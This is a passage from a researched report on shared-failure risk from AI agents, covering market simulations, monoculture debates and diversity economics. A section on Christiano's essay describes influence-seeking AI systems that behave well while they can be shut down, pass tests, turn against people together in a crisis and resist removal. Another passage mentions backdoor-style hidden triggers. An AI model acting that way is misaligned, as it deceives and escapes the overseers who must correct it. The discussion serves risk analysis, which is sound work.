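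*Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) derives this multiplier and notes that such selling has happened before. In October 1987, $60 billion to $90 billion of shares were managed under portfolio insurance, which used formulas that called for selling as prices fell. A handful of institutions did much of that selling. AI agents could bring similar rules to millions of small investors and carry them out immediately.

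### A simulated market of AI advisers

Kohli simulated a market in the shares of 20 large American companies, with AI agents managing clients' savings. To create realistic price histories, Kohli drew random blocks of about 20 days from 8,312 days of real returns between 1990 and 2022, which kept calm and turbulent periods intact. Each client's agent forms a view of the market, chooses shares, checks the client's risk and trades. The agents follow programmed rules and are not language models.

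Half of the agents reduce their clients' shareholdings when the market becomes more volatile. Three in ten agents halve a client's shareholdings when the client's savings have fallen more than 15% from their peak. The agents run these checks every day and trade immediately. Clients also consult their agents more often after large market moves. The agents' trades move prices, but four times as much selling has only about twice the effect. In the main runs, agents manage 5% of the market.

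#### Why millions of clients count as two

Kohli used data on real AI use to estimate how similar the agents' views would be. In September 2026 one provider accounted for 80.5% of worldwide chatbot use. At that month's market shares, two clients chosen at random have a 66% chance of using the same provider. For clients with different providers, Kohli set the correlation between their models' views at 0.48. The average correlation over all pairs of clients is then 0.82. Kohli also assumed that 40% of the variation in each agent's view came from the client's own circumstances, which lowers the average to 0.49. The effective number is therefore about 2.0, however many clients there are. Even if every client had a different provider, it would rise only to 3.5, because their models' views would still be correlated.

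The 0.48 comes from *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), which gave seven language models the same 64 trading scenarios. The scenarios varied a share's recent price trend, its volatility, analysts' opinions and the gap between its price and underlying value. More capable models agreed more in the part of their trading that did not push prices back toward underlying value, even after accounting for whether two models came from the same provider. But *Machine Spirits* (2026) found that behavior varied widely between language models in simulated asset markets, so an estimate from seven models is an uncertain guide to how real agents would trade.

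#### Faster advice, larger falls

Kohli measured how far the agents' own trading lowered the market over five-day periods. In the worst 1% of periods, the fall was at least 1.4% when agents managed 5% of the market and at least 2.2% when they managed 15%.

For comparison, Kohli simulated a conventional robo-adviser, a program that manages savings by fixed rules. It used the same views as the AI agents but reviewed each client only once every 21 trading days, on staggered dates. The worst falls were 1.47 to 1.90 times as large with AI agents as with the robo-adviser, depending on how much of the market the agents managed. When they managed 5%, the ratio was 1.82, plus or minus 0.79, so the simulation is much better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

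Ordinary measures of risk hardly showed the difference. The market's annual volatility was 19.5% without agents and 19.7% when they managed 15% of it.

### Why more providers did not help

In Kohli's simulation, spreading clients over more providers did not make the market safer, although it should if the market behaves as though it had only two decision-makers. The table shows how several changes affected the worst market-wide falls.

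| Change | Effect on the worst falls | Margin of error, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Ten equal providers | +0.2% | 5 |
| Trades spread over five days | −24% | 6 |
| Risk rules that vary between agents | −52% | 6 |
| A limit on agents' trading when it surges | −35% | 4 |
| The last three together | −63% | 4 |

The number of providers made so little difference because agents' views mostly concern which shares to prefer. An agent that likes one company sells shares in another to buy more of that one. Even if all the agents agree, most of the money moves between companies and stays in the market. The whole market falls when agents sell shares of every kind, and in the simulation the risk rules cause most of that selling. Those rules respond to the same market swings whichever model a client uses.

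The three effective changes had no measurable cost to clients. They also worked better together. The trading limit applied on 14.6% of days when used alone, but on only 0.7% when the agents also had varied rules and traded more slowly. Which change worked best depended on the type of rule. When all the agents sold in response to volatility, varying the rules cut the worst falls by 65% and slower trading by 19%. When they all sold in response to losses, slower trading cut the worst falls by 34%, while varying the rules had no clear effect.

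Kohli also replayed past crises with agents managing 10% of the market. In 2020, when these companies' shares fell by about 40%, the agents deepened the fall by 8.6 percentage points. In the slower crisis of 2008, they made the low slightly less severe, because they had sold early and started buying again before the market bottomed. The danger therefore seems greatest in sudden crashes.

#### Where concentration still mattered

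A fault at one provider did more damage when that provider had a larger share of the market. Kohli gave agents a falsely pessimistic signal for five days. Prices fell by 1.05% when the signal reached only the clients of a provider with 80% of the market, and by 0.19% when it reached only the clients of one of ten equal providers. Diversity limits the damage from this kind of joint malfunction, as it did for a faulty sandbox or gateway, but adding providers did not help when the signal reached all of them.

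Kohli also concludes that shared views lead agents to crowd into the same individual shares. When agents acted more strongly on their views, individual share prices moved further, but the worst market-wide falls barely changed. The evidence that adding providers would reduce this crowding is weak. Among agents with strong views, adding providers reduced the movements of individual shares relative to the market by only about 5%. More personalized advice reduced them by about 15% but made market-wide falls somewhat worse.

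#### What the simulation leaves out

The main result depends on keeping the AI models separate from the risk rules. In Kohli's simulation, a client who changes provider gets a different view of the market but keeps the same rule for when to sell. In a real product, the model might choose the rule. If the most popular model usually advised clients to sell after a 15% loss, having many clients on that model would also synchronize their selling, and adding providers might help. Kohli's result therefore shows that varied models are not enough if the rules stay the same, but it does not show that they would be useless in every market.

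The simulation leaves out bonds and less-traded shares, and it represents other investors only through the way prices respond to the agents' trades. Real investors might soften a fall by buying cheap shares, or worsen it by selling before the agents do. Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, warned that trading agents could threaten liquidity provision, the supply of willing buyers and sellers (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*).

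The combined measures reduced the worst falls by 59% to 70% under 14 alternative assumptions, so the result doesn't depend on one choice of numbers. But all 14 are variations of the same model. Data on real agents' trades would provide a better test but do not yet exist at scale.

### Are agents on one model almost perfectly correlated?

Nagaraj and Lee (2026), two Federal Reserve researchers, give a much starker account of shared models in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*. They describe the failures of agents on one base model as "near-comonotone", meaning that the agents' losses rise and fall almost perfectly together. In an example with invented parameters, they calculate the reserve each agent would need to cover losses in 99% of cases. A single agent needs $2,245. In a fleet of 256 independent agents, each needs only $153, because losses average out across the fleet. If all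 256 share a model, each needs $782.

Those figures don't fit the description. If the losses moved together perfectly, each agent would still need $2,245 in a larger fleet. The agents that share a model need about a third of that. Sharing a model makes them five times as expensive to cover as independent agents, but even in this example their losses are far from perfectly correlated.

Nagaraj and Lee conclude that regulators should limit dependence on any single model before problems occur. That seems to conflict with Kohli's result, but their main argument concerns a shock that reaches every agent through the shared model. Kohli's test with a false signal also found that concentration matters in that case.

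The two papers are closer on joint action. Nagaraj and Lee show that agents with entirely different models can still act together if they copy each other more under stress. If each agent adds a share λ of the others' average harm to its own, the average harm is multiplied by 1/(1 − λ). If λ rises from 0.2 on calm days to 0.6 on stressful ones, the multiplier rises from 1.25 to 2.5, so harm doubles across the whole fleet at once.

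Nobody has tested whether real agents copy each other more under stress. Nagaraj and Lee cite an experiment by Hansen and Lee in which language models followed the crowd less than financial professionals had. Cascades, in which traders ignore their own information and copy others, made up 0% to 9% of the models' decisions, compared with about 20% of the professionals'. When told to maximize profit, the models copied others more in cases where copying was profitable. The companies that write agents' instructions may therefore affect herding as much as the companies that train the models.

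### Correlated automation failure

An exchange can halt trading and reopen the next day, but the largest worry is that many agents could fail together in a way people could not undo. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano called this a "correlated automation failure" in *What failure looks like* (2019).

Christiano imagined a future in which AI systems do much of the work of companies, police forces and armies. Developers would produce these systems by training them and keeping whatever performs well. Some of the trained systems might pursue influence for its own sake. They would still do their assigned jobs well, because good performance would bring them more responsibility. Tests might therefore not distinguish them from systems that pursued the intended goal, and stricter tests could select for systems that are better at passing tests. Once AI systems became too sophisticated for people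 to check, other AI systems would have to check them, and those could also be seeking influence. Christiano did not know how common influence-seeking systems would be, but thought it very plausible that ordinary training would produce them.

While people can still shut down and replace AI systems that misbehave, a system can best keep its influence by behaving well. Christiano argues that society could eventually depend on automation so heavily that it could not recover if many systems failed together. Influence-seeking systems might then gain more from a catastrophe than from continued cooperation. They would all face this change at about the same time, so they could turn against people together without agreeing to beforehand. As in the sell-off, separate agents would be responding alike to one signal, which doesn't require them to share a model.

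Christiano expected the breakdown to come during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack, when recovery would be hardest. A few systems would fail first. That would make conditions less like those the others had trained for, so more would fail. This could happen even if no system pursued influence. The hidden goals would matter most afterward, because they would make capable systems resist removal.

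#### Objections to the argument

In the comments on the essay, Richard Ngo pointed out that the most influential systems would also have the most to lose from a catastrophe, so they would have reason to restrain each other. He compared such a catastrophe to every world leader staging a coup at once. The world might not recover from that, but its severity doesn't make it likely.

Wei Dai replied that such a break might need little coordination, citing China's warlord era, when many military commanders took power for themselves without a strong agreement among them. Ngo answered that the outcome depended on how powerful each system was, and that coordination would be difficult among systems as powerful as companies but fairly easy among systems as powerful as countries.

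Carl Shulman doubted that the world would stay in a state of partial control for long. He expected people with fairly trustworthy AI to use it to build more trustworthy AI and undo much of the earlier damage. Christiano's median forecast was also that people would solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe, and his essay describes what failure might look like if they didn't.

### When people could not reverse a joint failure

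Ngo later became less confident in Christiano's scenario, partly because it didn't distinguish recoverable shocks from unrecoverable ones. A joint failure would be especially hard to reverse if it affected most critical functions, nobody could do the work by hand, the repair tools depended on the failed systems, and the flaw stayed hidden until the failure.

Uneven adoption makes it unlikely that most critical functions would fail today. Few of the British financial firms surveyed in 2026 gave agents much autonomy, and other industries will probably adopt them at different speeds. But an organization that doesn't use agents can still depend on others that do. A hospital, for example, needs electricity, deliveries and a working bank. Adoption may also become more even. Christiano expected countries that held back to fall behind economically and militarily.

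Human fallback can help even if it covers only part of the agents' work. If the furniture maker's clerks can process a tenth of its invoices by hand, they can pay the most important suppliers and leave the rest until the agents are working again. This stops being enough when there is more urgent work than people can do, or when they no longer understand the process. In the talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano says that AI systems could make the world harder for people to understand, while AI also takes over the work of learning how to use AI in each field. A clerk could then find that the old manual procedure no longer matches the company's business. In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano describes an extreme case in which people have delegated work to 100 billion AI workers. People would then have no alternative to the AI workers, which could stop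 them from reversing the change.

Restoring an earlier version of a model can quickly fix a bad update, but only if the earlier version lacks the flaw and engineers can still install it. If they rely on the failed agents to diagnose faults and operate the servers, the failure also delays the repair. A way to control the servers without those agents would remove that obstacle.

Rollback also can't undo what agents have already done. Nagaraj and Lee prove that monitoring agents while they run cannot reduce the risk of an irreversible disaster, assuming that monitoring cannot stop the irreversible action in time. The conclusion follows almost directly from that assumption. They count a check before the action, such as approval for a large payment, as prevention rather than monitoring, and their argument supports using such checks.

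Accidental flaws are unlikely to stay hidden for long in a widely used agent. If a flaw affects one task in a million and agents perform 10 million tasks a day, it causes about ten failures a day, which gives people a chance to find it before it does greater harm. This argument is much weaker for a planted flaw with a secret trigger, or for a system that behaves well until misbehavior would succeed. Christiano also warned that people who promptly fixed every small failure might never see a medium-sized one that would alert them to the larger danger.

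Multiplying the chances of these four conditions would underestimate the chance of an irreversible failure, because all four become more likely as society relies more on agents. Suppose heavy and light reliance are equally likely, and each condition has a 50% chance of holding under heavy reliance and a 1% chance under light reliance. Each condition then has an overall chance of about 25%, and multiplying the four gives about 0.4%. The actual chance that all four hold is about 3%, seven times as high. Dung and Mai (2025) make a similar point about AI safety measures, whose combined protection depends on how uncorrelated their failures are. Uneven adoption, human fallback and quick rollback offer protection today, but heavier reliance on agents could weaken them all at once.

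## Whether to diversify or to harden one standard

Users of a shared product can reduce the danger of a shared flaw by spreading out over several products, so that one flaw reaches fewer of them, or by staying on one product and spending the money they save on defending it. Security specialists have argued about this choice since 2003, mostly in relation to Microsoft Windows. The same choice arises for the sandboxes, gateways and models that AI agents run on.

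### The case for diversity

In their 2003 report *CyberInsecurity*, Geer and colleagues proposed that no operating system should run on more than half of the computers in a critical industry or in government. They also wanted Microsoft to publish the technical details that rivals needed to make compatible products, because customers locked into one product can't diversify. CCIA, the trade association that published the report, had warned about software monopolies during the antitrust case against Microsoft, but it said the seven authors had reached their conclusions independently.

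Daniel Geer publicly debated Scott Charney, Microsoft's chief security strategist, in June 2004. In the text of his speech, *Is an Operating System Monoculture a Threat to Security* (Geer, 2004), he argued that choosing a monoculture is a bet against undisclosed flaws. A vendor can repair a flaw once it is known, but until then it stays in every copy, and an attacker who finds it has to understand only one kind of target.

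Geer also argued that machines can differ and still form a monoculture if the share with a common vulnerability passes a critical level, which people may recognize only afterward. He was answering the security specialist Marcus Ranum, who had denied that Windows was a monoculture on the grounds that no two machines had the same settings, patches and antivirus software.

Geer did not count shared protocols as monocultures. When attackers exploited a protocol for managing network equipment, he blamed the use of the same program by almost everyone to handle the protocol's complicated data format. The Wi-Fi key flaw counts against this view, since it affected manufacturers who had written their own code. But the distinction matters for repairs, because a vendor acting alone can replace shared code but can't change a standard.

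Geer's 2007 essay in ACM Queue gave more weight to the case for uniformity. Identical computers are easier to manage, perhaps so much easier that an organization can manage all of them. But if the computers all differ, no single attack can reach them all. Geer looked to honeybees for a good compromise. A queen mates with about 12 males, although each mating flight puts her and the colony at risk. In an experiment that Geer cites, colonies were equally likely to become infected whether the queen had mated once or many times, but a larger and steadier share of workers survived in the colonies made genetically diverse by multiple matings.

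Diversity raised the bees' average survival, while dividing 1,000 organizations among ten suppliers left the average number of failures unchanged. The results differ because a disease, like a computer worm, spreads from one victim to the next, so resistant neighbors protect the others. The bee experiment therefore supports diversity against attacks that spread by themselves, but it is a poor guide to how much diversity a company should buy. Geer reasoned that nature wastes nothing, so the bees' level of diversity must be close to the best tradeoff, but that level doesn't account for the expense of training staff to run 12 kinds of computer.

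### The objections

Charney mostly argued against diversification as a remedy. Edward Felten, a Princeton computer scientist who attended, summarized the exchange in Princeton CITP's *Monoculture Debate*. Charney argued that if two operating systems each had half the market, attackers would learn to attack both. Or they might attack only one, since the Slammer worm had disrupted the internet after infecting fewer than 0.2% of its machines. Operating systems would therefore have to diversify "not into two but into millions", Charney said (Fisher 2004, *Security Experts Debate Danger of Computing Monoculture*). Felten agreed with both men that monoculture was dangerous and that its critics had no convincing remedy.

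Bruce Schneier signed the 2003 report, but in 2010 he published three objections to its argument in *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture*. The first, a version of Ranum's point, was that machines with the same software have different firewalls, antivirus programs and patches, which helps explain why the Storm worm reached only 1 to 10 million of its more than a billion possible victims.

Such differences protect against an attacker who has to break in from outside. They help much less when the fault arrives through a channel customers trust, as CrowdStrike's update and LiteLLM's malicious releases did. They help least with a hosted model, because every customer's requests go to the same weights, whatever firewall the customer uses.

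Schneier's second objection was cost. A company that runs half its machines on Windows and half on Linux needs experts in both, and he thought one system set up by experts was far more secure than two set up by people who knew each less well. Dave Aucsmith had made a similar point about airlines in *Monoculture* (Geer and Aucsmith, 2003). They standardize their fleets to make buying, flying and maintaining them cheaper, rather than buying as many types of aircraft as possible in case a design defect grounds one.

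Schneier also objected that two varieties are little better than one. South American farmers grew hundreds of kinds of potato, while a company can realistically run two operating systems or buy routers from three vendors. His argument is good for determined attackers, who can prepare an attack for each product, but weak for accidents, which don't adapt. In the CrowdStrike outage, a company with half its servers on Linux would have kept those servers running.

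### One way in, or some survivors

Schneier added that variety can make a network less secure, because a network is roughly as secure as its weakest component and a varied network has more kinds of component to attack. Geer was describing a different harm when he held that variety makes society more secure.

Suppose there are three products, and each has an independent 10% chance per year that attackers find a usable flaw in it.

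| Harm occurs if attackers break | Everyone uses one product | Users divide among three products |
|---|---|---|
| At least one product in use | 10% | 27% |
| At least two thirds of the machines | 10% | 2.8% |
| Every machine | 10% | 0.1% |

Running all three products nearly triples a company's risk of having its customer records stolen, because an intruder needs only one way in. But a region that needs some of its hospitals to stay open benefits if they use three different products, because the chance of losing all of them falls by a factor of 100.

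The same distinction settles an argument in the comments on Felten's post. One reader wrote that if Windows, Mac and Linux each had a third of the market, the internet would be three times as vulnerable, because a worm on any one of them could flood the network. Felten accepted that a little diversity might make flooding attacks more likely to succeed, but thought it would probably also give some protection against attacks that wipe disks. A flooding attack needs only a small share of machines to harm everyone, while a wiping attack harms only the owners of the machines it reaches.

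Variety is therefore more useful between organizations than inside one trusting network. If the furniture maker standardizes on one product and its competitor on another, neither has given intruders an extra way in, and no single flaw stops both. Aucsmith's airline can sensibly fly one type of aircraft, and travelers are still better protected if other airlines fly different ones. This protection depends on the organizations not trusting each other's systems. If the furniture maker's agent acts on whatever its supplier's agent sends, an intruder who breaks into the supplier's system may be able to attack the furniture maker without finding a flaw in its system.

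### One product whose copies differ

Automated diversity gives everyone the same product but changes hidden details in each copy. In the most common form, the operating system places a program's code and data at different positions in memory on each machine. Many attacks have to redirect the program to an exact position in memory, and if the attacker gets that position wrong, the program usually crashes before the attacker gains control.

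Suppose each machine runs a program with a layout chosen at random from 65,536 possibilities, and an attack works on only one of them. If attackers try it once on each of a million machines, they take over about 15. Without randomization, they could take over all one million.

Kenneth Birman and Fred Schneider, computer scientists at Cornell, combined this technique with the case for standardizing. In *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context* (2009), they called a monoculture with automated diversity "a very sensible defense". *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software* (Schneider, 2008) gives their reasoning at more length. The report, from a workshop on the US Air Force's plan to put almost identical software on all its new desktop computers, divides attacks by what they exploit.

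| Attack | What it exploits | Effect of one standard product | Effect of automated diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration | A careless setting | Helps, because experts can prepare one setup for everyone | None |
| Technology | A programming or design error | Makes the damage wider, because every copy has the error | Stops some attacks, mostly those that depend on memory layout |
| Trust | One system's trust in another | Leaves fewer kinds of first victim than a varied network | None |

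Birman and Schneider expected attackers to exploit careless settings first, because that is easiest. A standard setup would remove that opportunity, and attackers would then turn to programming errors, which would require automated diversity as a defense. Whether standardizing first and diversifying later is the right order depends on how common each kind of attack is, and the workshop had no data on that. The LiteLLM gateways that Wiz found with a default key or no key give some support to starting with a standard setup. A locked one would have protected them, but one with a bad default would have exposed every gateway.

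#### What automated diversity does not stop

Randomization turns many break-ins into crashes. In the example above, attackers would control 15 of the million machines, and a program would crash on up to 999,985 others. That trade-off suits a company guarding its customers' bank details, but not a hospital in the middle of an operation. Schneider warned the Air Force that the technique doesn't help where systems have to stay available.

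The protection also depends on chance and on keeping the layout secret. An attacker who can keep trying may eventually guess the layout, or may learn it from the record a program leaves when it crashes. *N-Variant Systems* describes a defense that needs no secret. The computer runs two or more variants of a program side by side on the same input. The variants are built so that no attack of a certain kind can work on all of them. For example, a memory address that is valid in one variant can be invalid in the other. An attack that relies on that address makes the variants behave differently, which reveals the attack. The drawback is that the computer has to run the program at least twice.

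No form of randomization changes what a program is supposed to do, so it can't stop an attack that uses the program's intended behavior. It wouldn't have prevented the main incidents of recent years. Log4Shell abused a feature that worked as written. LiteLLM's malicious releases would have run properly in any memory layout. CrowdStrike's sensor would still have read past the end of its list and crashed. A hidden instruction in an email would still work on every agent that uses the same model, because moving the model's weights in memory doesn't change its answers. Automated diversity is most useful in the sandboxes and gateways around the model, where it mainly protects against memory errors.

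Sameness can even help defenders. In *Application Communities*, Locasto, Sidiroglou and Keromytis proposed that many copies of one program watch for flaws and attacks and warn each other. If checking a whole program would double its running time, a hundred identical copies could each check a hundredth of it and run about 1% slower. Because all the copies have the same flaws, a warning from one is useful to every user. Users of a hundred different programs could not share the work this way. But some copy has to detect the attack first, and its warning has to reach the others before the attack does. No warning could have arrived in time for customers who received CrowdStrike's update in the same minute.

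### When diversity is worth its price

Schneier's advice to put all the eggs in one basket "and then guard that basket" depends on how much safer the guarded basket is. Suppose a single supplier would fail in a given year with probability p, and each of k equal, independent suppliers with probability q. Suppose also that the harm grows as the number of organizations affected, raised to the power a, so that doubling the number affected doubles the harm if a is 1 and quadruples it if a is 2.

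With N organizations, the expected harm is pN^a under one supplier. Under k suppliers it is kq(N/k)^a, ignoring years in which more than one fails. Diversity does less harm when

q/p < k^(a − 1)

The table shows how many times as likely to fail each smaller supplier can be before diversity stops being worthwhile.

| How harm grows | Two suppliers | Ten suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion (a = 1) | 1 | 1 |
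| a = 1.5 | 1.4 | 3.2 |
| With the square (a = 2) | 2 | 10 |
| With the cube (a = 3) | 4 | 100 |

Suppose the harm from an outage grows as the number of failed organizations raised to the power a. If one hardened supplier is ten times safer than each of ten others, diversifying causes less expected harm only when a exceeds 2. When technicians restore organizations one after another, a is almost exactly 2, because doubling the number of failures doubles both the number of organizations waiting and their average wait. The repair queue alone would therefore make the two arrangements about equally harmful. Diversifying would be better only if large outages also caused some further harm, such as leaving patients with no other hospital to go to.

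The two-supplier column is also an answer to Schneier's third objection. If a is 2 and each of the two suppliers is as reliable as a single one would be, using both halves the expected harm, which is more than a slight improvement. But the 50% limit that Geer and colleagues proposed would increase the expected harm if it made each supplier more than twice as likely to fail.

When failures are common, ignoring overlapping failures makes diversity look better than it is. If p is 1% and q is 10%, several of the ten suppliers will often fail in the same year, and counting those overlaps raises the break-even value of a from 2 to about 2.4. If p is 0.1% and q is 1%, the break-even value stays close to 2.

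#### How much safer a hardened standard is

Nobody in this debate measured q/p, and Birman and Schneider noted in their report that engineers had no principled way to compare such designs. In *On market concentration and cybersecurity risk*, Geer, Jardine and Leverett (2020) describe how concentration can both raise and lower risk. Large providers can afford specialists and see more threats. An antivirus company with more users, for example, meets new malware sooner and can protect everyone else from it. They also cite evidence that smaller financial firms have larger direct losses from cyber incidents than bigger ones, possibly because they invest less in security.

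Large providers also attract more attacks. One model that Geer, Jardine and Leverett cite implies that rational malware writers would have ignored Apple's computers until Apple had about a sixth of the market. Better defenses may not make up for this. Suppose a large provider stops 99.9% of attacks and faces 1,000 a year, while a small one stops 99% and faces ten. The large provider has a 63% chance of at least one break-in that year, compared with about 10% for the small one. The small provider is safer only because it faces fewer attacks, so it would lose that advantage if everyone moved to it.

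This penalty applies only to attacks, because accidents such as bad updates aren't aimed at large suppliers. The ratio can therefore differ between two dangers to the same product. A single sandbox might be safer than ten against programming errors, because few people can write a good one, but more dangerous overall against attackers, because it is a more attractive target.

The value of a also differs between users. Rosenzweig (2021), in *The Cyber Monoculture Risk*, thought that most organizations could accept the risk of a monoculture because it costs less, but that national defense systems could not. He cited a market study that put Microsoft's share of the US government's office software market at 85%. He disclosed that his consulting firm had clients with interests in such purchases. The formula supports his distinction, though not necessarily his remedy, because losing every defense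 system at once is much worse than losing them one at a time.

Society can also choose a mix between the two extremes. Suppose a is 2, and the only alternative to a hardened product is ten times as likely to fail. Moving everyone to the alternative would multiply the expected harm by ten, and splitting users equally would nearly triple it. But moving one user in eleven would reduce the expected harm by about 9%, because the largest possible failure becomes smaller. Those users would face ten times the risk for everyone else's benefit, so few would volunteer.

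### Why buyers may choose too little variety

Felten described this problem on his blog, Freedom to Tinker, in 2004. Users of a popular product suffer more from malware because attackers prefer to target it and because infections spread more easily among them. Felten called this extra risk the "monoculture penalty". A buyer who chooses the popular product considers its own penalty, but has no reason to care that it also raises the penalty for existing users.

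Suppose 99 companies use a product, and each loses $10 a year for every other company that uses it. One more company would gain $1,500 a year from compatibility and lose $990, so it joins. The other 99 companies then lose another $10 a year each, or $990 together, so the new company's decision adds $1,980 in losses and $1,500 in gains.

The example leaves out that the new user may also make the product more useful to the other 99, who can now exchange files with it. If that is worth more than $10 to each of them, the company was right to join. Felten acknowledged that a monoculture might be efficient. *Is There a Cybersecurity Market Failure* argues more generally that a cost to others isn't enough to prove that a market has failed, and warns that careless regulation could do more harm than good. Felten's argument gives a reason to expect too little variety, but knowing whether a particular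 market has too little would require measuring both the cost and the benefit to other users.

#### A better algorithm that makes everyone worse off

Buyers can also lose from sharing a product even if it never breaks down and nobody attacks it. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved this for a model in which two firms each hire one person from the same applicants. Each firm can rank the applicants with its own reviewer or with a more accurate algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking. The firms then hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked person still available.

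In a simplified case, one applicant is worth 100 to either firm and the others are worth nothing. A firm's own reviewer ranks that applicant first 60% of the time, and the algorithm does so 80% of the time. Otherwise, each ranks that applicant last. The table shows a firm's expected gain.

| | Rival uses the algorithm | Rival uses its own reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses the algorithm | 40 | 56 |
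| Firm uses its own reviewer | 36 | 42 |

A firm gains more with the algorithm whatever its rival does, so both adopt it, and each can expect 40. Each could have expected 42 if both had kept their less accurate reviewers. Two firms using the algorithm both miss the star 20% of the time, while two independent reviewers both miss it only 16% of the time. The total is highest, at 92, when one firm uses the algorithm and the other uses its own reviewer.

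Kleinberg and Raghavan's theorem requires two conditions. First, when two independent and equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, each ranking's first choice must still be better on average than its second. Second, the firm that hires second must do better when the firm that hired first used a less accurate ranking. If both hold, then for any level of reviewer accuracy there is a more accurate algorithm that both firms will adopt, even though this leaves them jointly worse off.

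The proof uses a tipping point, the accuracy above which a firm will switch from its own reviewer to an algorithm its rival already uses. Under the first condition, the firm would prefer an independent ranking of equal accuracy, so the algorithm has to be somewhat more accurate than the reviewer before the firm will switch. At the tipping point, the firm does equally well with either. Under the second condition, it would do better still if it kept its reviewer and its rival used an ordinary reviewer too. Both firms would therefore gain if neither used the algorithm, and this remains true slightly above the tipping point. In the example, the tipping point is an accuracy of 75%, and adoption leaves both firms worse off until accuracy reaches 84%.

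The loss from sharing is often small and sometimes zero. Kleinberg and Raghavan give one case in which the total quality of the people hired falls by about 4%, and another in which each of three firms' results falls from about 0.552 to 0.551. Under one standard model of ranking errors, sharing makes no difference. Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) proved in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* that when firms choose their advice selfishly, the total is still at least half of the best possible total, for any number of firms and sources of advice.

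The argument compares the firms' actual choices with the best arrangement. If at least half the value hired in the best arrangement is in people whom other firms now hire earlier, the actual total already includes that half. Otherwise, more than half is in people who are still available when their firm's turn comes, and each firm could get at least its share of that value, on average, by switching to the advice it would use in the best arrangement. Since no firm wants to switch, the firms together already get at least half the value of the best arrangement.

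The ceiling assumes that no applicant has negative value and that the advice is more likely to rank any two applicants correctly than incorrectly. It weakens if a shared source has a systematic bias. It also applies only to ordinary operation, so it doesn't limit damage from an outage or attack.

Both results apply when users compete for the same thing, such as underpriced shares, cheap timber or skilled staff. They don't apply to the furniture maker's invoice agent, because reading an invoice correctly takes nothing away from a competitor that does the same. For that kind of work, a more accurate shared model is better under normal conditions, and the case for diversity depends on what happens when something goes wrong.

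### Whether AI makes diversity cheap

Businesses mostly sided with Schneier on cost. After the 2003 report, they bet that diversification would cost more than it returned, according to eWeek's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia*. In 2026, AI agents made it much cheaper to write a second version of a large program.

Bun is a widely used program for running and building JavaScript software. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, converted 535,496 lines from the programming language Zig to another, Rust, in 11 days by supervising Anthropic's Claude. He estimated that a small team would have needed a year. Claude translated 1,448 files, and other copies of Claude, shown only the changes and told to find faults, reviewed every line. Bun's existing tests, with a million individual checks, did not depend on the language Bun was written in,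 so they could test the new version too. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun.

The rewrite still took much of an expert's time. Sumner spent about three hours planning the translation with Claude, tried the method on three files, and then monitored the work for most of the 11 days. When he found a problem, he changed the process that produced the code instead of correcting the code by hand. Early on, for example, copies of Claude disrupted each other's work, so he changed their instructions to forbid the commands that caused the disruption.

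Bun's new version was meant to replace the old one, not to add diversity. By July it was running on millions of devices inside Anthropic's coding tool, as Willison found by inspecting the tool's files. The users had moved together from one monoculture to another. In a comment that Willison (2026) quoted in May, the programmer Mitchell Hashimoto concluded that programming languages had become interchangeable. That makes it easier to leave a language with a serious flaw, but it protects nobody when the flaw appears unless some users are already running the other version.

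#### How different the second version would be

Keeping both the Zig and Rust versions of Bun would have protected users against some flaws but not others. Sumner chose Rust because its compiler rejects many memory errors that had caused crashes in the Zig version, such as using memory after releasing it. An attack on one of those errors would often fail on the Rust version. But he asked for a close translation with the same architecture, so both versions would probably share any design mistake. They also rely on the same outside libraries, including the JavaScript engine and the encryption code, and a flaw in either would affect every user.

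The two versions also shared their tests. Those tests made such a fast rewrite credible, but if none of them covers a case, both versions can get it wrong and still pass. CrowdStrike's repeated tests missed the 21st field for the same reason. A more independent second version would start from the specification, with new tests and a different design. It would cost more to build and lose some of the assurance from the old tests.

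Versions written by one model may also share that model's errors. In Nogueira and colleagues' tests, voting helped less when one model had written all the programs. Sumner's reviewers worked separately from the writer but were also Claude. They caught bugs that the compiler had accepted, so a second look by the same model is worth having, though it is less likely to catch a mistake that Claude habitually regards as correct.

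Shared errors quickly reduce the value of extra versions. Suppose each version has a 1% chance of failing in a year, and harm grows with the square of the number of users affected. Splitting users evenly between two independent versions halves the expected harm. If half of each version's risk comes from errors that all versions share, the reduction is only 25%, and adding more versions can never bring it above 50%. Having different models write the versions should help to the extent that the models make different mistakes.

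A second version can reduce harm even if it is less reliable than the first. If harm again grows with the square of the number of users affected, and each version serves half the users, the second can be up to three times as likely to fail as the first before the split does more harm than good. This margin matters because new code hasn't had the years of use in which people find faults.

#### What stays expensive

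Writing a version is a one-time task, but someone has to maintain both versions for as long as people use them. Each new feature and security fix has to go into both, and support staff have to know which one a customer has. AI agents can do part of that work, but Schneier's objection was mainly about the expertise needed to run two systems well. A vendor might manage two versions more easily than its customers could. It could assign half of its customers to each version and give them all the same features, so no customer would have to learn two systems.

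AI also makes it easier to attack several products, which strengthens Charney's objection. A model that can translate a program from Zig to Rust may also help an attacker adapt an attack from one sandbox to another. Alternative versions that are easy to produce with AI should therefore protect better against accidents, such as a bad release of one version, than against a capable attacker with the same tools.

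Only some of an agent's substrate is cheap to duplicate in this way. Gateways, file readers and container runtimes are ordinary code, and a good set of tests can describe most of what they should do. Data centers, however, have to be physically built. An AI agent also can't produce a rival to a leading model in 11 days, so for models, users still depend on the few developers who can afford to train one.

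## Limiting, insuring and supervising shared failures

A company that can't replace a shared component can still limit the damage when the component fails. Doing so usually costs far less than building a second product, and it works even if every competitor keeps using the same component.

### Releasing an update in stages

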